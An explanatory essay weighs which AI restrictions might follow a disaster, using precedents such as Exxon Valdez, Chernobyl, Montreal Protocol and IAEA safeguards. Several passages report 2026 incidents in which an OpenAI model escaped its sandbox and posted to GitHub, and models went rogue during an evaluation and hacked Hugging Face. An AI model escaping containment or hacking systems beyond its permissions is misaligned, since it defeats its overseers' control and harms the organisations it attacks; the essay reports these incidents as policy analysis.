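# Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities After a Disaster: Lessons from Nuclear, Biological and Other Dual-Use Technologies

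## What would be restricted after an AI disaster, and on what grounds?

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge, materials or tools can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Some chemicals are used to make both pesticides and nerve agents. Researchers who study a virus to develop a vaccine may learn how to make it more dangerous. The encryption that protects bank transfers also hides criminals' messages. Governments have restricted each of these at some point. A restriction is any binding limit on developing, releasing, accessing or exporting a technology, from a licensing requirement to a full ban.

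Artificial intelligence (AI) is dual-use in the same sense, and many of the people who build it expect it to cause a disaster soon. Governments would then come under pressure to ban or limit the capability that caused the disaster. Limiting a dual-use technology takes away good uses along with bad ones, and the gains people would have had without the restriction are its forgone benefits. The history of the older technologies is evidence about both whether such limits hold and what benefits they forgo.

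### Incidents, near misses and disasters

Software security is the plainest AI example of dual use, because a model that can find flaws in programs helps whoever runs it. OpenAI has argued that such models could let security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, understand how an attacker might chain several together, and repair them at machine speed. It made this argument in July 2026 while explaining how its own models had broken into another company's systems, according to the Axios report *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

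A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, listed this capability as well as help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, automated hacking of many targets, and the use of deception to evade human control. Specialists have complained that such lists are too vague to base a law on. A company that cannot tell which capabilities count may report everything or nothing.

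The most careful vocabulary for events comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. In one near miss, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, after which the company paused it.

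An AI disaster, the most severe category on the OECD scale, is a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. For a disaster to lead to new laws, people must also notice the harm and trace it to AI, and society must still be able to respond. The examples are still hypothetical, such as a cyberattack that shuts off power and water across a region. The theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers in 2026, allegedly by a hacker in China using AI tools, was an incident but far from a disaster.

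A warning shot is a disaster or near miss that alerts people to a greater danger of the same kind. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the phrase for accidents that might turn humanity against further AI development, and they allow that a near-accident could be enough. The strongest candidate so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, which was a near miss rather than a disaster. OpenAI said that its models had gone rogue during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Two days later, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress in response, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a page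 from Lieu's office.

### Who expects a disaster, and who is preparing for one

In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* that "later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). He meant an AI-powered attack on energy generation, not a nuclear accident. The attack, with or without a human directing it, would cause a massive brownout and take down the financial system or the power grid for an extended period. Hinton said society could recover from this, and that world leaders other than Donald Trump would "sit up and take notice". Later that month, he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl'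 is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) describes him as firmly in favour of slowing development and unpersuaded that the fear of China getting there first is a reason to press on.

Top executives at Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), OpenAI and other firms are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connectivity, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

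These forecasts are opinions. Hinton offered no calculation, and Curi's insiders are anonymous. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said that it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable; Anthropic declined to comment. The story does show how the firms expect politics to go. Their planners assumed, a month before the midterm elections, that Democrats would gain ground and move fast to shut AI down. They also saw three obstacles to a shutdown: a Congress that lacks the expertise to respond, an economy that now depends on building AI infrastructure, and the many open-weight models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model.) Executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing at present, but they are hurrying to educate members of Congress because they want to shape the measures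 that leaders will turn to after a disaster.

In March 2026, before the July break-in, several chief executives privately said that they feared a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), which cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively. By December, voters in the midterms had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and a Politico poll had found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports both figures, along with a Senate speech in which Sanders, an independent from Vermont, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If the firms are right that Congress will take up ideas already in circulation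 during a crisis, the existing proposals show what it would probably restrict.

### The possible restrictions, from mildest to harshest

**Reporting duties** prevent concealment but restrict very little else. Moran's proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the US Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious. *AI models are escaping their cages*, a piece on the website of Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill. Developers could still build, release and sell whatever they liked. The value of such a duty depends on its design. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and examines choices such as whether companies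 must report near misses, where the mandatory threshold sits, and whether the agency that receives the reports is also the regulator. A duty to report only actual harm would not have covered the sandbox escape.

**A licence before release** keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. The United States has only a voluntary arrangement, under which officials may examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A bipartisan bill from six House members would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors the Commerce Department accredits, as Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A release licence does not restrict training or internal testing, so it would not have covered either of the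 July events, which happened before release, while OpenAI was still working with the models in-house.

**Staged access** gives a capability first to vetted users, and to others only after checks or defences are in place. This shuts out anonymous attackers for a while, during which a bank or hospital can use the model to fix its own software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was under roughly this arrangement in 2026, when it returned in a limited capacity with added safeguards after the government had forced it offline. Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded to the break-in at his company by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", but a vetting list is unlikely to include them all.

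**An export control** requires a government licence to pass listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. It is meant to restrict people abroad without affecting the home market, which is harder to do for a service that runs over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that led Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

**Withdrawal** takes a model out of service after release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Lieu and Moran, would require frontier companies to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a company loses control. Such an order stops one system quickly, but competing models stay available, as do copies of open-weights models that have already been downloaded. This is one reason to doubt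 that a government could switch off all AI. Curi notes that experts have questioned whether it could, although the proposal has support in both parties and from some of the industry.

**A cap on computing power** would restrict the specialised chips used to train large models. These chips are scarce and extremely difficult to make, so they form a chokepoint, a scarce input through which a government can control a technology. Cappelen and colleagues point to proposals for monitoring chips so that a government could restrict the use of any chip sold anywhere in the world, and to the harsher option of forbidding the manufacture of chips that could train a sufficiently powerful model. They think careful limits of this sort would let relatively safe AI research continue. Existing models would also remain in use. However, better algorithms let developers train the same capability with less computing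 power, so a cap that restricts developers today may restrict nobody in a few years unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

**A ban on a line of research** forbids the attempt itself. In September 2026 Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News compares to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). How much such a ban would still allow depends on where lawmakers draw the line, and Cappelen and colleagues describe three options. Lawmakers could permit current systems and forbid anything more powerful, which spares today's users but leaves a fuzzy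 boundary. They could forbid machine learning altogether, on the view that the danger lies in optimisation algorithms as such. Or they could forbid artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages, which would leave hardly anything permitted.

This list is ordered by how much each measure restricts developers, which may not match how much it affects everyone else. A ban on superintelligence would take nothing away from someone who uses a chatbot at work today, whereas withdrawing a popular model, a milder measure on the list, would stop that person's work immediately. After a disaster, people will want to ban the capability that caused it, but a general-purpose model's capabilities are hard to separate. Finding software flaws, for example, takes much the same skill as writing software. A law can name the capability in its preamble, but its operative clauses have to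 restrict something an inspector can identify, such as a model, a customer, a chip or a laboratory, and restricting any of these also restricts harmless uses.

### Three conditions for a ban

Cappelen and colleagues consider how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One of their answers is a collective ban on research that makes AI more capable. They say such a ban would require the relevant decision-makers to be convinced that AI is extremely dangerous and that its risks outweigh the benefits of developing it. The decision-makers must also be able to coordinate, because AI development is a race in which a party that stops alone gives up its own rewards while its rivals go on creating the risk for everybody.

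Of these conditions, disasters help most with conviction. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying in an interview some years ago that "Right now, we don't have an emergency", and a regional blackout would be one. The historical record is the place to look for which accidents have this effect. A disaster may also ease coordination by creating a Schelling point, an option so obvious that the parties settle on it without long bargaining. Here that might be a ban on the specific capability that did the damage. Some of the labs in the race would welcome the help. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that by September 2026 AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that they could not safely adopt alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs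 "seems absurd".

Cappelen and colleagues do not claim that accidents would also help people judge whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. A blackout provides evidence about the danger but little about what AI contributes to medicine, research or ordinary office work, which is about as much the day after as the day before. Those contributions also grow over time. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", as people build AI so deeply into private life, culture and the economy that resisting further development becomes increasingly hard. The firms' planners had noticed the same problem when they listed the economy among the obstacles to a shutdown.

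This is how forgone benefits become part of the justification for a restriction, and not merely a complaint that its opponents raise afterwards. Write H₀ for the harm to be expected without the restriction, H₁ for the harm to be expected with it, and B for the forgone benefits. The restriction is worth having, on this simple reckoning, only if

H₀ − H₁ > B.

The left-hand side is the harm the restriction prevents, which can be far smaller than the harm people fear. If downloaded models would leave four-fifths of the danger in place, a shutdown order would prevent only the remaining fifth, however terrible the disaster that prompted it. A disaster can justify raising everyone's estimate of H₀, but it does not by itself lower H₁ or B.

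Cappelen and colleagues frame the conditions as an explanation of what would bring about a ban, but a ban can come about for bad reasons. For example, they mention that powerful people might forbid further AI development because it threatens a status quo that favours them. Those people would have weighed only the risks and benefits to themselves. A ban is justified only if the risks and benefits are weighed for everyone it affects, including those who would have gained from the technology and may never learn that they lost anything.

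The politicians already disagree on this point more than on the danger. In the Senate speech, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might prove misplaced and that AI might proceed safely and benefit humanity, then said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He was claiming that a mistaken ban would do less harm than a mistaken permission, which requires an estimate of B as much as an estimate of the risk. Moran, who wants the government to be able to shut down a rogue model, said when introducing the bill that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should".

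A disaster therefore strengthens the argument for restriction by convincing people of the danger and giving them a limit to agree on, but someone still has to show that the limit does more good than harm. How much good it must do depends on how much people give up for it. A seven-day reporting rule only has to justify the paperwork, while a permanent ban on superintelligence has to justify losing whatever cures and discoveries such a system would have produced. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a ban stable enough to last for thousands of years.

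## When do disasters lead to lasting restrictions?

Most disasters do not lead to lasting restrictions on the technology involved. Those that do tend to give the final push to a workable proposal that already exists, and even then the resulting law is often mild. Political scientists have studied this question since the 1980s, mainly through earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the four kinds of event that Thomas Birkland compared in *After Disaster* (1997).

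### How an event becomes a rule

The standard account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy and published his theory in 1984. He described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The first is the problems that might get officials' limited attention. The second is the solutions that specialists keep refining, whether or not anyone is asking for them. The third is politics, meaning the public mood, the balance between the parties and what interest groups want. Occasionally all three line up, and for a short time legislators can pass a measure that could not have passed a month earlier. Kingdon called this a policy window, and he used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who have a proposal ready and wait for a window to open. Most windows close before a law is passed because attention moves to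 another problem.

A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change by forcing a problem onto the agenda. Kingdon called this a focusing event, a term he used loosely enough to include a policymaker's personal experiences. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains Birkland's narrower definition of a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland added the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect an event will have. He measured the effect by tracking the agenda for about two years afterwards.

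The Exxon Valdez oil spill went through every step from disaster to rule. In March 1989 the tanker ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The spill drew immediate attention. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, estimated that the *New York Times* published about 308 more articles a year mentioning oil spills in 1989–1991 than in other years, after adjusting for the amount of oil spilled. Identifying who was responsible took little investigation because it was clear which ship the oil came from and who owned it. Congress already had proposals to draw on, since it had debated oil-spill legislation for years without agreeing on a law. The spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), the act phased in double hulls for tankers and barred some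 tankers from the sound where the spill happened. The double-hull rule has lasted, and tankers have continued to ship oil under it.

The sequence can break at any step. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem, then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. Opponents of a new rule can exploit this by delaying the vote until the debate has turned to costs, as *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) notes. They can also dispute what the event means. DeLeo and colleagues write that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. Attribution can also fail, especially if the company responsible controls the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites oil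 and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data during important policy windows, though it does not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

Birkland has become less confident that governments learn the right lesson from a disaster. In his earlier books, he implied that an event draws attention to the real underlying problem. In the 2019 paper, he called that account incomplete at best, because a large disaster becomes a symbol that each group interprets to suit its aims. He still thinks disasters can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but not that they create new policies on their own.

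### What makes an accident persuasive

According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban on AI research if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting that system. People will be tempted to blame human error or to assume that engineers can remove the feature at fault, and either explanation lets development continue.

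People are more likely to support a ban after a larger accident, but larger accidents are less likely to happen. If *p(s)* is the chance of an accident of size *s*, and *b(s)* is the chance that such an accident leads to a ban, then the overall chance that an accident leads to a ban is roughly the sum of *p(s)* × *b(s)* over all sizes. For an accident that destroys humanity, *b(s)* is zero because no one would be left to pass a ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small accident has a 60% chance of happening and a 1% chance of leading to a ban if it does, while a huge but survivable one has a 5% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to a ban. The small accident adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a ban and the huge one adds 2.5. With these figures, most of the chance of a ban comes from an accident that probably will not happen and that nobody should want.

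*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that having someone to blame also makes restrictions more likely. It compares COVID-19, which killed millions but changed little, with the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to much stricter regulation even though no deaths have been conclusively linked to it. The essay attributes the difference to people seeing a pandemic as a natural event, whereas a meltdown gives politicians and journalists an industry to blame. It argues that a large technology company would be an even better target.

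Readers of the essay pointed out other differences between the two cases. A country can prevent meltdowns on its territory through its own rules, but it cannot prevent pandemics that way. Pandemic preparedness takes public money, while the cost of holding back an industry is harder to see. Opponents of nuclear power were already organised in 1979. One reader also noted that the strict rules applied to civilian power and left military programmes largely alone, which would be a poor precedent for AI if a few large laboratories were doing the most dangerous work. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, we cannot conclude from them that the culprit made the difference.

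It might not be clear that AI was to blame for a disaster. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that organisations define, categorise and monitor AI incidents inconsistently, which makes incidents harder to compare. If a terrorist used a model to help design a virus, the virus itself might not reveal this, and the logs might be spread over several accounts or not exist. A cyberattack would be easier to trace. But attackers already use AI so widely that its involvement may not surprise anyone, and if a hostile state were behind the attack, people would probably direct most of their anger at that state. Cappelen and colleagues mention the opposite problem, that people who want a ban might fake an accident and blame it on AI.

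Two further conditions matter for a technology that is still improving. First, the disaster has to happen early enough for a restriction to make a difference. A pandemic that exhausted governments while AI research continued would not meet this condition. Second, the disaster has to turn people against the technology. It can instead make them want more of the technology if that seems to be the best defence. For example, a bank that has been hacked with AI might buy an AI system to find its remaining security flaws.

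### Cases that point different ways

The *Hindenburg*, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, burned while landing in New Jersey in May 1937. Cappelen and colleagues credit the disaster with ending the development of airship technology. Large passenger airships did disappear quickly and have not returned, but this did not depend on a law against them. Aeroplanes would soon carry passengers across the Atlantic faster, so travellers gave up little by avoiding airships. A ban on a dangerous AI capability would have to restrain people who still wanted that capability.

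Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, states adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and both remain in force forty years later. The IAEA already had staff who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The fallout crossed borders, and nobody could seriously dispute its source. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Its secrecy exposed a specific gap in international law, because no general treaty required countries to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident.

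One of these treaties requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other sets out how states help each other afterwards, but neither restricts reactors. Some governments went further at home. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear plants after a referendum. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed internationally on nothing stronger than a non-binding action plan, so the severity of an accident does not alone determine how strong the response will be.

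COVID-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl but led to a slower agreement. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It covers preparedness, the sharing of medical supplies and access to samples of dangerous pathogens, although governments postponed the details of pathogen access. The organisation has no power to enforce it, and the United States stayed out. The agreement is too recent for anyone to know how long it will last, and it places duties on governments rather than limiting a technology. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was never a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Experts had expected a pandemic, this one was not confined to a particular place, and the harm built up over months. People also disagreed about where the virus came from, which made it hard to decide what to restrict.

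Some technologies kill people every day without prompting a ban. Cappelen and colleagues cite roughly seven million deaths a year from air pollution and more than a million from cars. Governments have imposed exhaust limits and seat belts, but they have not systematically banned the machines that cause the harm, and cars continue to get bigger. These deaths are spread over thousands of places, and most voters depend on the technology. Harm from AI could follow the same pattern if it took the form of constant fraud and small hacks, because people would get used to it before any single event shocked them.

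The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 alarmed Americans without harming anyone. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and put federal money into science teaching, but nobody restricted rockets. AI Impacts lists "Sputnik moment" as a term for an event that makes a country realize its competitors have a technology it lacks, and change course in response. A frightening demonstration of a Chinese AI system could easily have this effect in Washington and speed up the AI race.

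A disaster can also lead to restrictions on a technology that did not cause it, because an angry public may restrict whichever technology it already distrusts. Mad cow disease spread through cattle feed made from animal remains and had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but AI Impacts includes it among the events behind Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. European opposition to these crops rose sharply between 1996 and 1999. Supermarkets dropped the products, and national bans amounted to a de facto moratorium that AI Impacts described as still in place in 2023.

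Two cases come closest to what advocates of AI restrictions have in mind. One is the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the press revealed in 1972 that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. For half a century since, research on human subjects at institutions with federal funding has needed approval from a review board. The scandal followed others in 1964 and 1971, and some hospitals already had review committees that Congress could copy. This fits research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, which found that opportunities for policy change tend to arise after repeated experience of a problem and seldom after one isolated event.

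The other case is the ozone layer. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were damaging it, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. After the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol within two years, and it has since phased out nearly all of the chemicals worldwide. Governments could ban a whole class of products because DuPont, the largest producer, had developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit. If they capped the capability of AI models, there would be no such substitute, at least for uses that need the most capable model.

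### The disasters nobody remembers

Every case so far is famous, which makes disasters look more influential than they are. A researcher who studies only disasters that changed the law can't tell whether the features they share, such as graphic pictures or a clear culprit, caused the change, because those features may be just as common among disasters that changed nothing. To find out, the researcher has to choose cases without regard to what happened afterwards.

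In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether disasters led to reform in 85 countries. Under a United Nations plan, each government had graded itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in each country's average grade between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of floods, storms and other natural hazards it suffered in the earlier period, and with the resulting deaths, economic losses and people affected. They measured the hazards and their effects against the country's own long-term average. If disasters drove reform, countries hit harder than usual should have improved more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after the researchers allowed for income, starting grades and type of hazard.

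Governments may rate their own work too generously, and a flood has no manufacturer that a legislature could regulate. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that governments reform more after worse disasters, but weaker evidence about accidents in an industry.

Kahn studied how members of the US House of Representatives voted on 15 measures tied to five man-made disasters: Three Mile Island, the toxic waste dump at Love Canal, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. He compared these votes with the members' votes on other environmental measures. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side on the measures tied to a disaster. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the environmental side on those measures.

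This may be because sponsors ask for more after a disaster, not because legislators become less willing to regulate. Kahn notes that a strategic environmentalist might start with an aggressive bill and fall back on a weaker one. The votes after Three Mile Island are consistent with this explanation. Opposition to building more nuclear plants rose from 30% of Americans the month before the accident to 45% the month after. Eight months later, the House rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 votes to 135, even though it would have affected eight plants at most. But members supported weaker measures, voting 217 to 161 on the same day to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met specific safety rules. Another measure, which added $5 million for training inspectors, passed by 350 to 10. The long gap in American reactor building that followed did not come from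 a ban by Congress.

*Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, describes a similar range of responses to crises in industrialised democracies, from cosmetic changes that disguise inaction to tighter standards and reorganised government agencies. Together, this evidence suggests that a legislature is more likely to respond to an AI disaster with reporting duties and extra money for testing than with a ban. A disaster larger than any of these might lead to a different response, but there have been too few on that scale to tell.

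### Responses to AI incidents so far

AI incidents have mostly prompted talk and temporary measures. In 2025, after hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to automate most of an attack, the company argued that the abilities they had misused were also crucial for cyber defence, which was a reason to keep developing the models. But after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 how well an unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws, the Trump administration took on what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper of the industry. Officials later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were reacting to what the model could do, with few published rules. This was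 quicker than waiting for Congress, but an administration can lift such restrictions as easily as it imposes them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face had one of the three features that Cappelen and colleagues list, because OpenAI said that AI had caused it. It lacked the other two, since the harm was small and OpenAI could point to a remedy. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, also said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

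A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,224 signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried mainly that AI systems could soon do most of the work of building their successors, faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause.

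OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Famous people signed it, but few ordinary staff did at first. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces an early count in which the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Zvi called the petition the most important open letter in years and defended its caution, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, thought the wording too soft. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse.

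In Kingdon's terms, the signatories were trying to prepare a solution before the next policy window opens. They conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier together, so the solution would not be ready if a disaster happened now. A slowdown would also face strong opposition. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that companies and policymakers fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

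There is also no agreement on who should act first. The employees had appealed to the federal government, but in September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws appealed to the companies instead. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the frontier laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development.

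## What does the control of nuclear material suggest for AI?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for slowing AI development everywhere at once. Governments have had such tools for uranium and plutonium for more than half a century. The record suggests that governments can restrict a dual-use technology for decades and keep most of its benefits, as long as the dangerous part depends on something scarce that inspectors can measure. Advanced chips meet that condition today, but a fixed limit on chips would become ineffective within a few years as algorithms improve.

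### The nuclear chokepoint

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bombs require, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20% uranium-235, but a practical warhead needs at least 80%. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to separate it from the spent fuel. Anyone who wants a bomb therefore has to get material from an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant.

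Few countries have an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In a chapter of *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016), the nuclear policy specialist James Acton counted 71 states with significant nuclear activities but only 15 that operated one. He estimated that developing a useful enrichment capability would cost a state at least a few hundred million dollars, even if it worked from stolen designs. Most experts think terrorists could not make weapons-usable nuclear material.

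Governments can therefore restrict a small part of the industry and leave the rest alone. As Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, the United States seeks agreements with nearly 50 countries in which each country receives reactor fuel and promises not to enrich uranium. The forgone benefit (B in the terms used earlier) is small because the country gives up making its own fuel but keeps the electricity.

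Inspectors also need to know how much material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. People often take these figures for the minimum a bomb needs, but *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) calls this a mistake. The threshold is based on physics, but choosing it is also partly a decision about budgets. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

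### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration in which a state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the layout of each facility, including where material enters, moves and leaves. The state must start describing a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. Inspectors use the layout to choose where to measure.

Next comes material accounting, which works because uranium and plutonium do not appear or vanish outside a reactor. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in the product and the waste. For each period, inspectors calculate:

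material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the amount of material unaccounted for is zero. But real measurements have errors, and in a large plant small errors add up. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Inspectors also check only a sample of what a state declares, so they can be statistically confident that nothing is missing, but never certain.

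The timing of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors also look for known tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another plant for the visit.

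The last step, the response, is the weakest. The IAEA cannot stop anyone from building a bomb, but its board can refer a violation to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Acton notes that people often compare safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock. Like an alarm, safeguards deter those who expect detection to bring a response.

Governments have often failed to act on nuclear violations, or have taken years to do so. The IAEA's board found North Korea in violation in 1994, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA had enough evidence for a formal finding against Iran by November 2003, but the board waited until 2005, partly because some members feared that a finding would give the United States an excuse to attack. Iran accepted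 strict limits in a 2015 deal, the United States left the deal in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. South Korea and Egypt also committed significant violations, which came to light in 2004 and 2005, but the board made no finding against either country, and the United States had worked hard to protect South Korea, its ally.

A clean inspection result can cover only part of a country's nuclear program. The IAEA concluded that the items under its safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. All three countries have nuclear weapons. They never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their safeguards apply only to particular facilities and materials.

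Acton nevertheless finds it hard to deny that safeguards have helped, because nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than nuclear technology. Safeguards are not the only reason, since alliances and fear of retaliation have also discouraged states from building bombs.

### Two shocks that tightened the rules

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. A buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must normally accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and members promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

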